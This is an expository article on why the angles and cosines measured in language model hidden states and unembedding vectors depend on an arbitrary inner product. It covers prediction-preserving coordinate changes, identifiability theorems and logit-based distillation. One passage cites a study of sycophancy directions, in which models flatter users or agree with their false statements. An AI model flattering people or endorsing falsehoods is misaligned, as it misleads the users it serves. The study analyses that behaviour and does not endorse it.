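# Non-identifiability of language model representation geometry and the choice of inner product

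## Hidden states, unembedding vectors and inner products

The representation geometry of a language model is the pattern of lengths, angles and distances among the vectors that the model computes as it processes text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, infer that a model represents two concepts similarly when their vectors point in nearly the same direction, and that it keeps them apart when the vectors are at right angles. This geometry is non-identifiable in the statistical sense, which means that the model's output probabilities do not determine it. Angles can change while every prediction stays the same. Measuring an angle also requires an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors into a single number, and the researcher has to choose that rule.

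### From a context to next-token probabilities

A language model takes in a stretch of text, the context, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them or more. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a starting vector for each token in the context and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe two blocks in each layer: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds an update to it, so that the vector after layer ℓ is

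h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its width d, the number of coordinates in each vector, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

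The model predicts the next token directly from the vector at the last position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole context. After the last layer, the model normalises this vector by rescaling it to a standard size and then multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor. The result is the hidden state, written λ. A vector taken from the residual stream just after the last layer has not been normalised, so it is not yet λ. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the normalisation explicitly in its formula for the output.

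The model also stores one vector for each token y in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector γ(y). Multiplying λ and γ(y) coordinate by coordinate and adding up gives the token's score, or logit, λᵀγ(y). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one, which makes them all positive, and divides by the total, which makes them sum to one:

P(y | λ) = exp(λᵀγ(y)) / Σ exp(λᵀγ(y′)), with the sum running over every token y′.

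The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels in the ratio of token y's probability to token z's. The logarithm of that ratio, called the log-odds of y against z, is λᵀ(γ(y) − γ(z)), the difference between their logits.

The running example is a model small enough to work out by hand, with a vocabulary of three tokens, vectors of width d = 2, and a context for which λ = (2, 1).

| Token | Unembedding vector γ | Logit λᵀγ | exp(logit) | Probability |
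|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.727 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.268 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

The log-odds of token 1 against token 2 is 2 − 1 = 1, which makes token 1 about 2.7 times as likely.

### What an inner product adds

An inner product takes two vectors u and v from the same space and returns the number uᵀMv, where M is a d × d matrix. M has to be symmetric, so that the order of u and v makes no difference, and positive definite, so that uᵀMu is above zero for every vector except the zero vector. When M is the identity matrix the rule reduces to the ordinary dot product, and the inner product is Euclidean. The familiar geometric quantities all come from M:

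- the length of u is √(uᵀMu);
- the cosine of the angle between u and v, also called their cosine similarity, is uᵀMv divided by the product of their lengths;
- u and v are orthogonal when uᵀMv = 0;
- the orthogonal projection of u onto v, the part of u that lies along v, is v multiplied by uᵀMv / vᵀMv.

In the three-token model, γ1 = (1, 0) and γ2 = (0, 1) are orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product, and each has length 1. The matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is also symmetric and positive definite. With this M, the inner product of γ1 and γ2 is 1 and each has length √2, so the cosine of the angle between them is ½ and the angle is 60 degrees. The projection of γ1 onto γ2 changes from zero to (0, ½). The coordinates of γ1, γ2 and λ do not change, and neither do the three probabilities.

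The logit λᵀγ(y) is computed like a Euclidean inner product, but λ and γ(y) belong to different spaces, and pairing them requires no inner product, so the formula contains no M. A shopping bill is calculated the same way, by multiplying each quantity by its price per unit and adding the results. If the shop switches from kilograms to grams, the quantities go up by a factor of a thousand, the prices per unit go down by the same factor, and the total stays the same. But the measured similarity between two baskets can change, because a kilogram of flour now counts as 1,000 instead of 1. Comparing two hidden states is like comparing two baskets, and comparing two unembedding vectors is like comparing two price lists, so both comparisons require an inner product.

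### Vectors, covectors, probes and steering

Mathematicians call the two roles vector and covector. A vector, in the strict sense, is here a displacement that one can add to a hidden state. A covector is a linear function that takes a hidden state and returns a number. Despite its name, an unembedding vector is a covector, because it maps the hidden state λ to a logit.

Two standard tools in interpretability research are probes, which use covectors, and steering vectors, which are vectors. A probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers fit to hidden states to read off a property, such as whether a text is in French. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) writes the probability that a hidden state λ has the property as σ(βᵀλ + b), where the list of weights β is a covector, b is a constant offset, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any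 number into the range from 0 to 1. A steering vector δ is a displacement that researchers add to a hidden state, as λ + tδ with a strength t, to push the output towards some property. Researchers often use the mean difference for δ, which is the average hidden state of texts that have the property minus the average for texts that lack it.

A readout β and a displacement δ are both stored as lists of d numbers, so people can, and often do, steer a model by adding a probe's weights directly to a hidden state. Park, Nief and colleagues call this a type mismatch, valid only if the geometry is Euclidean. In general, converting δ into a readout requires an inner product on hidden states, with matrix M, and gives Mδ. Converting β into a displacement gives M⁻¹β. Leaving M out is equivalent to setting it to the identity.

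The choice of inner product matters even in the three-token model. The readout β = (1, −1) gives the log-odds of token 1 against token 2, which start at 1. Adding β moves λ to (3, 0) and raises the log-odds to 3. Adding (2, 0) instead moves λ to (4, 1) and also raises them to 3, but token 3 is about twenty times as likely after the first move as after the second. The readout alone does not determine which displacement corresponds to it, because every displacement that raises βᵀλ equals M⁻¹β for some choice of M.

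The difference also appears in trained models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a continuous family of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three models of roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters. Each family ranged from the mean difference to a version of it corrected for how widely the hidden states spread within each class. They tested each direction both as a probe and as a steering vector, holding the disturbance to the model's predictions on unrelated text at a fixed level. Steering favoured directions closer to the mean difference than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They also use different maps to transfer displacements and probes from one model to another. They transfer a displacement through a linear map fitted from the first model's hidden states to the second's, and a probe through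 the transpose of the map fitted in the reverse direction.

Probes and steering vectors both rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts such as gender or language as directions. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three forms of it. In the subspace form, differences such as γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") all lie along one line. In the measurement form, a linear probe on the hidden state gives the concept's log-odds. In the intervention form, adding a suitable steering vector changes the concept without changing others. They proved that if the subspace form holds among unembedding vectors, the measurement form follows, as the log-odds formula above suggests. If it holds among hidden states, the intervention form follows. These proofs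 apply to the final hidden state, but Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, which the proofs do not cover.

### What a report of near-orthogonality measures

Claims about angles are common in this literature, often that two directions are nearly orthogonal. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, asked whether flattering a user and agreeing with a user's false statement come from a single mechanism. They computed mean-difference directions for each behaviour on nine datasets, took the main direction shared across the datasets, and compared the resulting directions by cosine. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both sycophantic and genuine agreement at every layer. They took this to suggest that the model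 encodes praise along a different axis. LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, compared the direction produced by a short story about a man who rode a desert animal in Egypt with the direction for "desert". The cosine was −0.04 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 in Gemma-2-9B, and they concluded that the two directions are distinct in Llama and partly overlap in Gemma.

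These cosine similarities are usually computed as the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths, as in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). This is the cosine with M set to the identity. The comparison requires some choice of M because both vectors are displacements of hidden states, rather than one displacement and one unembedding vector.

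Chance would also produce a value near zero. The overlap between a fixed direction and a random one in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d (Svozil, 2025, *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*), or 0.016 for a width of 4,096. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports a 99.9 per cent range of ±0.036 for random pairs sampled in about 8,000 dimensions. By that standard, Llama's −0.04 is hard to distinguish from the cosine of two arbitrary directions, while a cosine of 0.2 would be about thirteen times the typical chance overlap at a width of 4,096. This baseline also depends on a choice of M, since "random" here means spread evenly over a Euclidean sphere.

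In Svozil's account, orthogonality means that if someone reads a feature by taking the dot product of the hidden state with the feature's own direction u, a component along an orthogonal direction v adds nothing to the reading. It does not follow that the two concepts are logically unrelated, statistically independent or causally separate inside the model. Even this consequence depends on using u as its own probe, which is the Euclidean way of converting a vector into a covector. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that a linear readout instead needs each feature's probe to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' displacements. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the hidden state and "happy" adds (1, 1). The displacements are 45 degrees apart, yet the probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" recover the two features exactly, because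 each probe gives 1 on its own feature and 0 on the other.

Vennemeyer and colleagues write that geometric separation alone does not imply functional independence, and also steer each behaviour separately. They find that the targeted behaviour shifts strongly while the others hardly move, which is evidence about how the model responds to intervention. The cosine instead measures the Euclidean angle between two displacements at one layer, in the coordinates in which the developer released the weights. How much that angle reveals about the model depends on whether other coordinates that give the same predictions would also give the same angle.

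## Changing the angles between vectors without changing any prediction

Other coordinates with the same predictions are easy to construct, and most of them give different angles. Take any invertible d × d matrix A and any fixed vector b, and change the two sets of vectors together:

- every unembedding vector γ(y) becomes γ′(y) = Aγ(y) + b;
- every hidden state λ becomes λ′ = A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A.

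This paired map is called a change of coordinates. The shop's switch from kilograms to grams was a simple case, with b = 0 and a diagonal A that only rescales each coordinate. A general A also mixes the coordinates.

### Why the probabilities stay the same

The new logit of token y is

λ′ᵀγ′(y) = (A⁻ᵀλ)ᵀ(Aγ(y) + b) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ(y) + λᵀA⁻¹b = λᵀγ(y) + k, with k = λᵀA⁻¹b.

Transposing A⁻ᵀ gives A⁻¹, which cancels A and leaves the old logit plus the number k. This number depends on the context, through λ, but is the same for every token. Softmax turns it into a factor eᵏ that multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels and every next-token probability stays the same in every context. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) includes a short proof that two lists of logits give the same probabilities if and only if they differ by one number shared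 by all tokens.

Training on predictions cannot determine which version is right. The usual loss at each position in a text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Both versions give that token the same probability, so they have the same loss on every text, including text outside the training data. Any benchmark score or human rating that depends only on the model's output is also the same for both.

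Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers often add to the loss, is an exception because it depends on the vectors themselves. In *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) consider word2vec, an older method that learns two vectors for each word. They point out that with a penalty of this kind, the best-fitting vectors are unique up to a rotation, which preserves angles. Training may therefore favour some angles over others that give the same predictions.

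In their 2023 paper on the linear representation hypothesis, Park and colleagues asked whether training determines a natural inner product, and used the paired map above to show that it does not. If one fixes an inner product and changes the coordinates, the inner product of two concept directions generally changes too. They called this problem the unidentifiability of the inner product, and concluded that there is no obvious reason to expect calculations with the Euclidean inner product to be semantically meaningful. In 2026, Park and colleagues repeated that there is little reason to expect a Euclidean geometry, and proposed deriving the geometry from the output probabilities instead.

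Conversely, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, two models of the same width that make the same predictions must be related by a map of this form. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) similarly shows how to recover a final hidden state from the output probabilities, but only up to a linear transformation.

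### The three-token model in new coordinates

Let A have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let b = 0. Then A leaves γ1 = (1, 0) unchanged and moves γ2 from (0, 1) to (1, 1), so the angle between them falls from 90 to 45 degrees. The matrix A⁻ᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1) and moves λ from (2, 1) to (2, −1). The logit of token 2 is still 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1. The last column of the table shows a different choice of A.

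| | Original | A with rows (1, 1), (0, 1) | A with rows (1, −2), (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| γ2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| γ3 | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | (1, −1) |
| λ | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 5) |
| Logits | 2, 1, −3 | 2, 1, −3 | 2, 1, −3 |
| Angle between γ1 and γ2 | 90° | 45° | 153° |
| Angle between γ1 and γ3 | 135° | 153° | 45° |

Angles between hidden states also change, not necessarily in the same direction as those between the γ vectors. Two contexts with hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) start at 90 degrees. The first A moves them to (1, −1) and (0, 1), which are 135 degrees apart, but brings γ1 and γ2 closer together.

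A nonzero b changes the angles between unembedding vectors further. Adding b = (0, 1) after the first A gives γ1 = (1, 1) and γ2 = (1, 2), which are 18 degrees apart. All three logits fall by 1, so the probabilities stay the same. The shift cancels in the difference γ1 − γ2, which is (0, −1) with or without b. Park and colleagues therefore define their inner products on differences between unembedding vectors instead of on the vectors themselves.

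The last column also shows that token 1's nearest neighbour by cosine changes from token 2 in the original coordinates to token 3 after the second change of coordinates. The model still assigns token 3 a very low probability in this context. A list of a token's most similar tokens can therefore change while the model's predictions stay the same. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) proves that rotations and uniform rescaling preserve such lists, but that maps stretching some directions more than others generally do not.

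*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) measures this effect in small trained image classifiers. Cain multiplied the hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and the final layer's weights by its inverse, which left every predicted label unchanged. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the cosine between two images' hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average, and roughly two of each image's ten nearest neighbours changed. In a second network, trained on small colour photographs, Cain varied the matrix's condition number, which is the ratio of its largest stretch factor to its smallest. The cosines did not change at a condition number of 1, where the matrix is a rotation, but at 20 about 37 per cent of images had a different nearest neighbour. Although these networks classify images, their final layer does the same calculation as a language model's.

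### How much freedom there is

A suitable A can give two directions any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, provided that they are linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. Call the directions u and v and the target angle θ. One can choose freely where a linear map sends the vectors of a basis. So extend u and v to a basis of the whole space, and let A send

- u to (1, 0, 0, …, 0);
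- v to (cos θ, sin θ, 0, …, 0);
- the other d − 2 basis vectors to the remaining coordinate axes.

Because sin θ is not zero, the new vectors also form a basis, and A is invertible. The angle between Au and Av is θ. This angle cannot be 0 or 180 degrees, because an invertible map never sends two independent directions onto the same line. For two displacements of hidden states, the same construction fixes A⁻ᵀ instead of A. If a researcher reports a cosine of 0.1 between two concept directions at the final hidden state, some other version of the model makes exactly the same predictions but has a cosine of 0.9 between them.

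More than two directions can change at once. For word2vec, Yrjänäinen and colleagues prove that one can fix as many context vectors as there are dimensions, at any linearly independent values, and the model can still make every set of predictions it could make before. One could therefore choose all the angles among those vectors before seeing any text. But the same matrix A transforms every vector in the vocabulary, so not every angle is free. In the three-token model, γ3 = −(γ1 + γ2), so with b = 0 the new positions of γ1 and γ2 determine that of γ3. A real vocabulary has many more tokens than dimensions, so most of its cosines can change only together with others.

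The number of degrees of freedom is the number of free entries in M, the matrix of the inner product. M is symmetric, so its entries below the diagonal repeat those above it. That leaves d entries on the diagonal and d(d − 1)/2 above it, or d(d + 1)/2 in total. Requiring M to be positive definite limits the values of these entries but does not reduce their number. There are 3 free entries when d = 2 and 8,390,656 when d = 4,096.

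The probabilities fix none of them. Every symmetric positive definite M can be written as AᵀA for some invertible A. If one changes coordinates with that A, the ordinary dot product of two transformed differences of unembedding vectors is

(Au)ᵀ(Av) = uᵀAᵀAv = uᵀMv.

So every inner product is the Euclidean one in some version of the model that makes the same predictions. Changing M with the vectors fixed is equivalent to transforming the vectors with M fixed at the identity. The first A in the table corresponds to M with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The same change of coordinates corresponds to M⁻¹ on hidden states.

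Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, got the same number by counting the entries of A. These give d² degrees of freedom. Rotations account for d(d − 1)/2 of them and don't change any dot product, which leaves d(d + 1)/2. Changing the overall scale doesn't affect cosine similarity either, which removes one more.

Researchers commonly rank word embeddings by comparing the cosines between word vectors with human judgements of how similar the words are. Carrington and colleagues argue that one embedding may beat another on such a test because of an arbitrary choice among solutions that fit the text equally well. Their example is a popular tuning parameter that rescales the coordinates of an embedding by powers of a fixed set of numbers. Adjusting it can improve the score on word tasks but doesn't change the fit to the text, because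 it only moves the embedding along a one-dimensional path through the set of equally good solutions.

### Testing a reported number

Anyone with access to a model's weights can test whether a reported number depends on the coordinates. The test uses saved vectors, so it works even if the model's normalisation layers would prevent the transformer from producing the new hidden states.

1. Save the final hidden states for a set of contexts, after the last normalisation, together with the unembedding matrix. Convert both to 64-bit precision.
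2. Draw two random orthogonal matrices Q₁ and Q₂. For each one, fill a d × d matrix with independent standard normal numbers, compute its QR factorisation, and flip the sign of each column of Q whose matching diagonal entry in R is negative.
3. Choose d stretch factors between 1 and 10, put them on the diagonal of a matrix S, and set A = Q₁SQ₂. The condition number is then at most 10, which keeps rounding errors small. No numerical inversion is needed, because A⁻ᵀ = Q₁S⁻¹Q₂.
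4. Replace every γ by Aγ + b, with any b, and every λ by A⁻ᵀλ.
5. Recompute the probabilities and confirm that they match the originals up to rounding error.
6. Recompute the reported number from the new vectors with the original code.

Lee and Kondor ran the first part of this test on synthetic data, with 10 classes, 1,000 random hidden states of width 32, and 100 random choices of A and b. The largest change in any probability was 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. A much larger change usually means that the code transformed only one of the two sets of vectors or mixed up A and A⁻ᵀ. Whitening rescales hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves the token predictions unchanged only if the unembedding matrix changes to match.

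Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, ran a test of this kind on five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Karasan rotated the residual stream and confirmed that the most likely output tokens stayed the same and log-probabilities moved by less than 10⁻⁴. Karasan measured how many components a standard statistical procedure keeps when it summarises the hidden states of a retrieved document. The procedure sets its thresholds by shuffling each coordinate separately, so its result depends on where the axes lie. In the median comparison, rotation changed the number of components for 79 per cent of documents. It also changed 26 per cent of the final decisions about whether a document contained the evidence needed to answer a question.

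The procedure is partly random, so Karasan also reran it without any rotation, using a new random seed. None of 1,200 decisions changed, so chance does not explain the result. Any measurement with a random component needs the same control.

A rotation is enough to expose a measurement that depends on individual axes, but it doesn't change any cosine. Testing a cosine requires a matrix that stretches some directions more than others, which is why step 3 includes S. Even with S, a random A can make a cosine look more stable than it is. In a wide model, a random matrix stretches almost every given direction by nearly the same amount, because each direction is a mixture of thousands of stretched axes. At a width of 4,096, with stretch factors spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10, two orthogonal directions typically end up with a cosine of only about ±0.02.

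A suitable matrix can change the angle between two specific directions. Suppose that two displacements of hidden states are orthogonal and have equal length. Stretching the hidden states threefold along the line halfway between the displacements, while leaving perpendicular directions unchanged, raises the cosine between the displacements from 0 to 0.8. Shrinking the unembedding vectors threefold along the same line restores every logit to its original value.

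## What equal predictions imply about two models' representations

Changing a model's coordinates produces a second model with the same predictions. Two models trained separately, for instance from different random starting weights, can also make the same predictions. Neither was produced by applying a matrix A to the other, so the relationship between their hidden states could in principle be nonlinear, with straight lines in one model corresponding to curves in the other. For models of equal width, the converse result mentioned earlier rules out such a nonlinear relationship under mild conditions. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives a short proof that shows what the conditions are.

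### Two models of the same width

Write λ(x) and γ(y) for the first model's vectors for context x and token y, and λ′(x) and γ′(y) for the second model's. Both models have the same vocabulary and width d. The first model satisfies the diversity condition if

- its hidden states span the whole d-dimensional space, meaning that every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them;
- the differences between its unembedding vectors also span the whole space.

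The proof uses only log-odds and one matrix inversion.

1. Equal probabilities give equal log-odds, so λ(x)ᵀ(γ(y) − γ(z)) = λ′(x)ᵀ(γ′(y) − γ′(z)) for every context x and every pair of tokens y and z.
2. Pick d pairs of tokens whose differences γ(y) − γ(z) are linearly independent. Make these differences the columns of a d × d matrix L, and make the second model's differences for the same pairs the columns of L′. The d equations then read Lᵀλ(x) = L′ᵀλ′(x).
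3. L has independent columns, so it has an inverse, and λ(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀλ′(x). The matrix L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ does not depend on x, so it is the same for every context.
4. The vectors λ(x) span all d dimensions. A matrix of lower rank could not produce them, so L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ is invertible.

With A = L′L⁻¹, the result becomes λ′(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x). Substituting this into step 1 gives γ′(y) = Aγ(y) + b for some fixed b. This is the change of coordinates from the previous section, so under the diversity condition, two models of equal width agree on every prediction only if they are related in this way. Roeder and colleagues assume that both L and L′ are invertible. Step 4 replaces the assumption about L′ with one about the first model's hidden states, as *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) does.

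In the three-token model, the differences γ1 − γ3 = (2, 1) and γ2 − γ3 = (1, 2) are the columns of L. After the first change of coordinates in the earlier table, the same differences are (3, 1) and (3, 2), which are the columns of L′. The product L′L⁻¹ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and is the matrix A that produced the second version. Anyone who has both sets of unembedding vectors can therefore recover A without running either model.

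In *ICE-BeeM*, Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020) obtained a closely related result for models that use the same kind of dot product as an energy function. These models give a distribution over x for a known y, rather than over next tokens for a known context.

The condition on unembedding vectors requires at least d + 1 tokens. Language models have far more than that. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a width of at most 1,600. Roeder and colleagues note that randomly initialised vectors satisfy the condition with probability one. Training could still push the vectors close to a lower-dimensional subspace, in which case the condition holds but L is nearly singular. An error of size e in the log-odds can then move the reconstructed hidden state by as much as e divided by the smallest singular value of L.

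Roeder and colleagues trained two small word-embedding language models with two-dimensional hidden states on the same text. The two sets of hidden states looked different, but a fitted linear map aligned them almost exactly. In wider experiments, the match improved with more data, larger networks and longer training.

### Unused dimensions and different widths

Some models fail the diversity condition because of their architecture. If the final normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then only rescales each one, the hidden states all satisfy one linear equation and span at most d − 1 dimensions. The theorem also doesn't cover two models of different widths, since no invertible matrix maps between spaces of different dimension. Marconato and colleagues removed both restrictions.

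Let ℱ be the span of a model's hidden states and 𝒢 the span of its unembedding differences γ(y) − γ(y₀), where y₀ is any fixed reference token. Projecting 𝒢 orthogonally onto ℱ gives a subspace ℳ, and projecting ℱ onto 𝒢 gives a subspace 𝒩. (ℳ has nothing to do with the matrix M of an inner product.) Now let λ̂(x) be the projection of λ(x) onto ℳ, and γ̂(y) the projection of γ(y) − γ(y₀) onto 𝒩. Marconato and colleagues prove that

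λ(x)ᵀ(γ(y) − γ(y₀)) = λ̂(x)ᵀγ̂(y).

The next token's log-odds and probabilities depend only on these projections, so the part of a hidden state orthogonal to ℳ has no effect on them.

ℳ and 𝒩 have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. It equals the dimension of ℱ minus the dimension of the part of ℱ that is orthogonal to 𝒢. It is also the rank of the table of log-odds against y₀, with one row for each context and one column for each token. This table depends only on the model's predictions, so two models with the same predictions have the same effective complexity, even if one is much wider than the other.

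Two models are extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity and two linear maps R and S, invertible between the effective subspaces, satisfy

λ̂(x) = Rλ̂′(x) and γ̂(y) = Sγ̂′(y)

for every context and token, while leaving every product λ̂ᵀγ̂ unchanged. Theorem 5 of the paper states that two models have the same next-token distribution if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent. When the widths are equal and the diversity condition holds, the effective subspaces fill the whole space, S is the inverse transpose of R, and the theorem reduces to the earlier one.

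A small example shows how much freedom the unused dimensions leave. Suppose a model of width 3 has three tokens with unembedding vectors (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 0), and its hidden states fill the plane of the first and second coordinates. The differences between the unembedding vectors span the plane of the first and third coordinates. Projecting onto one plane and then the other keeps only the first coordinate, so ℳ and 𝒩 are both the first axis and the effective complexity is 1. The second model below has the same unembedding vectors but squares the second coordinate of every hidden state.

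| Context | Hidden state, first model | Hidden state, second model | Logits in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | (2, −1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 0, 2, 4 |
| 3 | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | 0, 3, 6 |

The angle between the first two hidden states falls from 72 degrees in the first model to 18 degrees in the second. The third hidden state is the sum of the other two in the first model but not in the second, so no matrix can turn one model's hidden states into the other's, even though all the predictions agree. A model of width 1 with hidden states 1, 2 and 3 and unembeddings 0, 1 and 2 gives the same logits.

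Large distortions of this kind are probably rare in trained models. Marconato and colleagues point out that they would dominate a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most. Published plots from such analyses instead show regular patterns, such as parallel differences between related words, which suggests that the vectors lie close to the effective subspaces. The theorem doesn't explain why, but Marconato and colleagues suggest that developers may happen to choose widths at which the diversity condition holds, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours such solutions.

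### Predictions that are close but not equal

These theorems assume that two models make exactly the same predictions in every context, which separately trained models never do. Marconato and colleagues note that two models would have to be equivalent if both reproduced the distribution of the training text perfectly. But a model's fixed width limits which distributions it can represent, and softmax gives every sequence a nonzero probability, including those that never occur in real text. No model of this form can therefore fit the text's distribution exactly, so two well-trained models can still disagree.

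Whether two models with nearly equal predictions have nearly equivalent representations depends on how the difference between their predictions is measured. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over contexts. For each context it is Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), where p and q are the two models' next-token probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence does not guarantee that the models' hidden states are nearly equivalent.

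The construction starts with a model whose unembedding vectors all have length ρ and point in different directions. The model predicts the token whose vector is closest in angle to the hidden state. Shuffling the vectors among the tokens, and moving each hidden state along with its predicted token's vector, gives a second model. Both models predict the same token in every context, but tokens that are neighbours in the first can be far apart in the second. As ρ grows, both models put nearly all the probability on the predicted token and the divergence between their output distributions goes to zero, while the hidden states don't change.

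Nielsen and colleagues simulated such pairs and compared the hidden states by their mean canonical correlation. This correlation is 1 when one model's hidden states are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, and near 0 when the two have no linear relation. Raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation never rose above 0.001.

KL divergence misses the difference because it weights each token by its probability. The log-odds between two very unlikely tokens hardly affect the divergence, but they help determine where a hidden state lies, as step 2 of the proof shows. In many contexts only a few tokens are plausible, so most of the log-odds that determine the geometry are between very unlikely tokens.

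Ordinary training can also produce models with different representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional hidden states on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so the predictions were not close. The experiment shows that equally good models can arrange their classes differently, but not that trained models with nearly identical predictions do so. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten clusters, while a language model's hidden states have thousands of dimensions.

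The same paper defines a stricter distance between distributions, which compares standardised log-probabilities without weighting them by how likely each token is. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the two models' representations is at most 2dε, where d is the representation width. This bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires ε to be below 1/(2d), or about 0.00012 for a width of 4,096. The bound was uninformative for the CIFAR-10 models. In synthetic experiments with 20 random seeds per setting, networks with wider internal layers learned closer distributions and more similar representations, even where the bound was uninformative.

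Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a simpler distance that works better. Centre each model's logits so that they sum to zero in every context, and let D² be the average squared distance between the two models' lists of logits. Then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(dμ),

where μ is the d-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance of the logits across contexts. If D² is a tenth of dμ, the correlation is at least 0.9. The guarantee is weak when μ is small, which happens when the logits barely respond to some direction of the hidden state.

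KL divergence can also bound D², but only if no token's probability falls below some τ > 0. The bound is then D² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL. If a model sometimes gives a token a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the factor multiplying KL is about 2 × 10¹³, so the bound allows a very large D² even when the divergence is tiny.

This has a practical consequence for distillation, in which developers train a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The 2026 experiments compared students trained to minimise KL divergence with students trained to minimise squared logit distance. The datasets were an artificial one with seven labels, CIFAR-100 photographs, and SUB, a set of bird images also labelled with an attribute such as crest colour. On SUB, a linear probe could read the attribute from the teacher's representations with an accuracy of 0.92. The results are averages over five teachers with five students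 each.

| Dataset | Student minimises | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Probe accuracy for attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.580 | – |
| Artificial | Squared logit distance | 0.999 | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 0.480 | 0.515 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit distance | 0.493 | 0.763 | – |
| SUB | KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
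| SUB | Squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

On the bird images, the two kinds of student name the species about equally well, but a probe for the attribute does little better than chance (0.03) on the KL students. A researcher who finds a concept in a teacher therefore cannot assume that a distilled copy also represents it linearly. Matching logits also has a drawback, because the student copies noise in the teacher's scores for unlikely labels. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run the comparison on language models. They also note that other researchers have observed linear similarity between networks trained with the usual loss, which is closely tied to KL divergence, so something besides the loss, perhaps the early phase of training, may produce the similarity.

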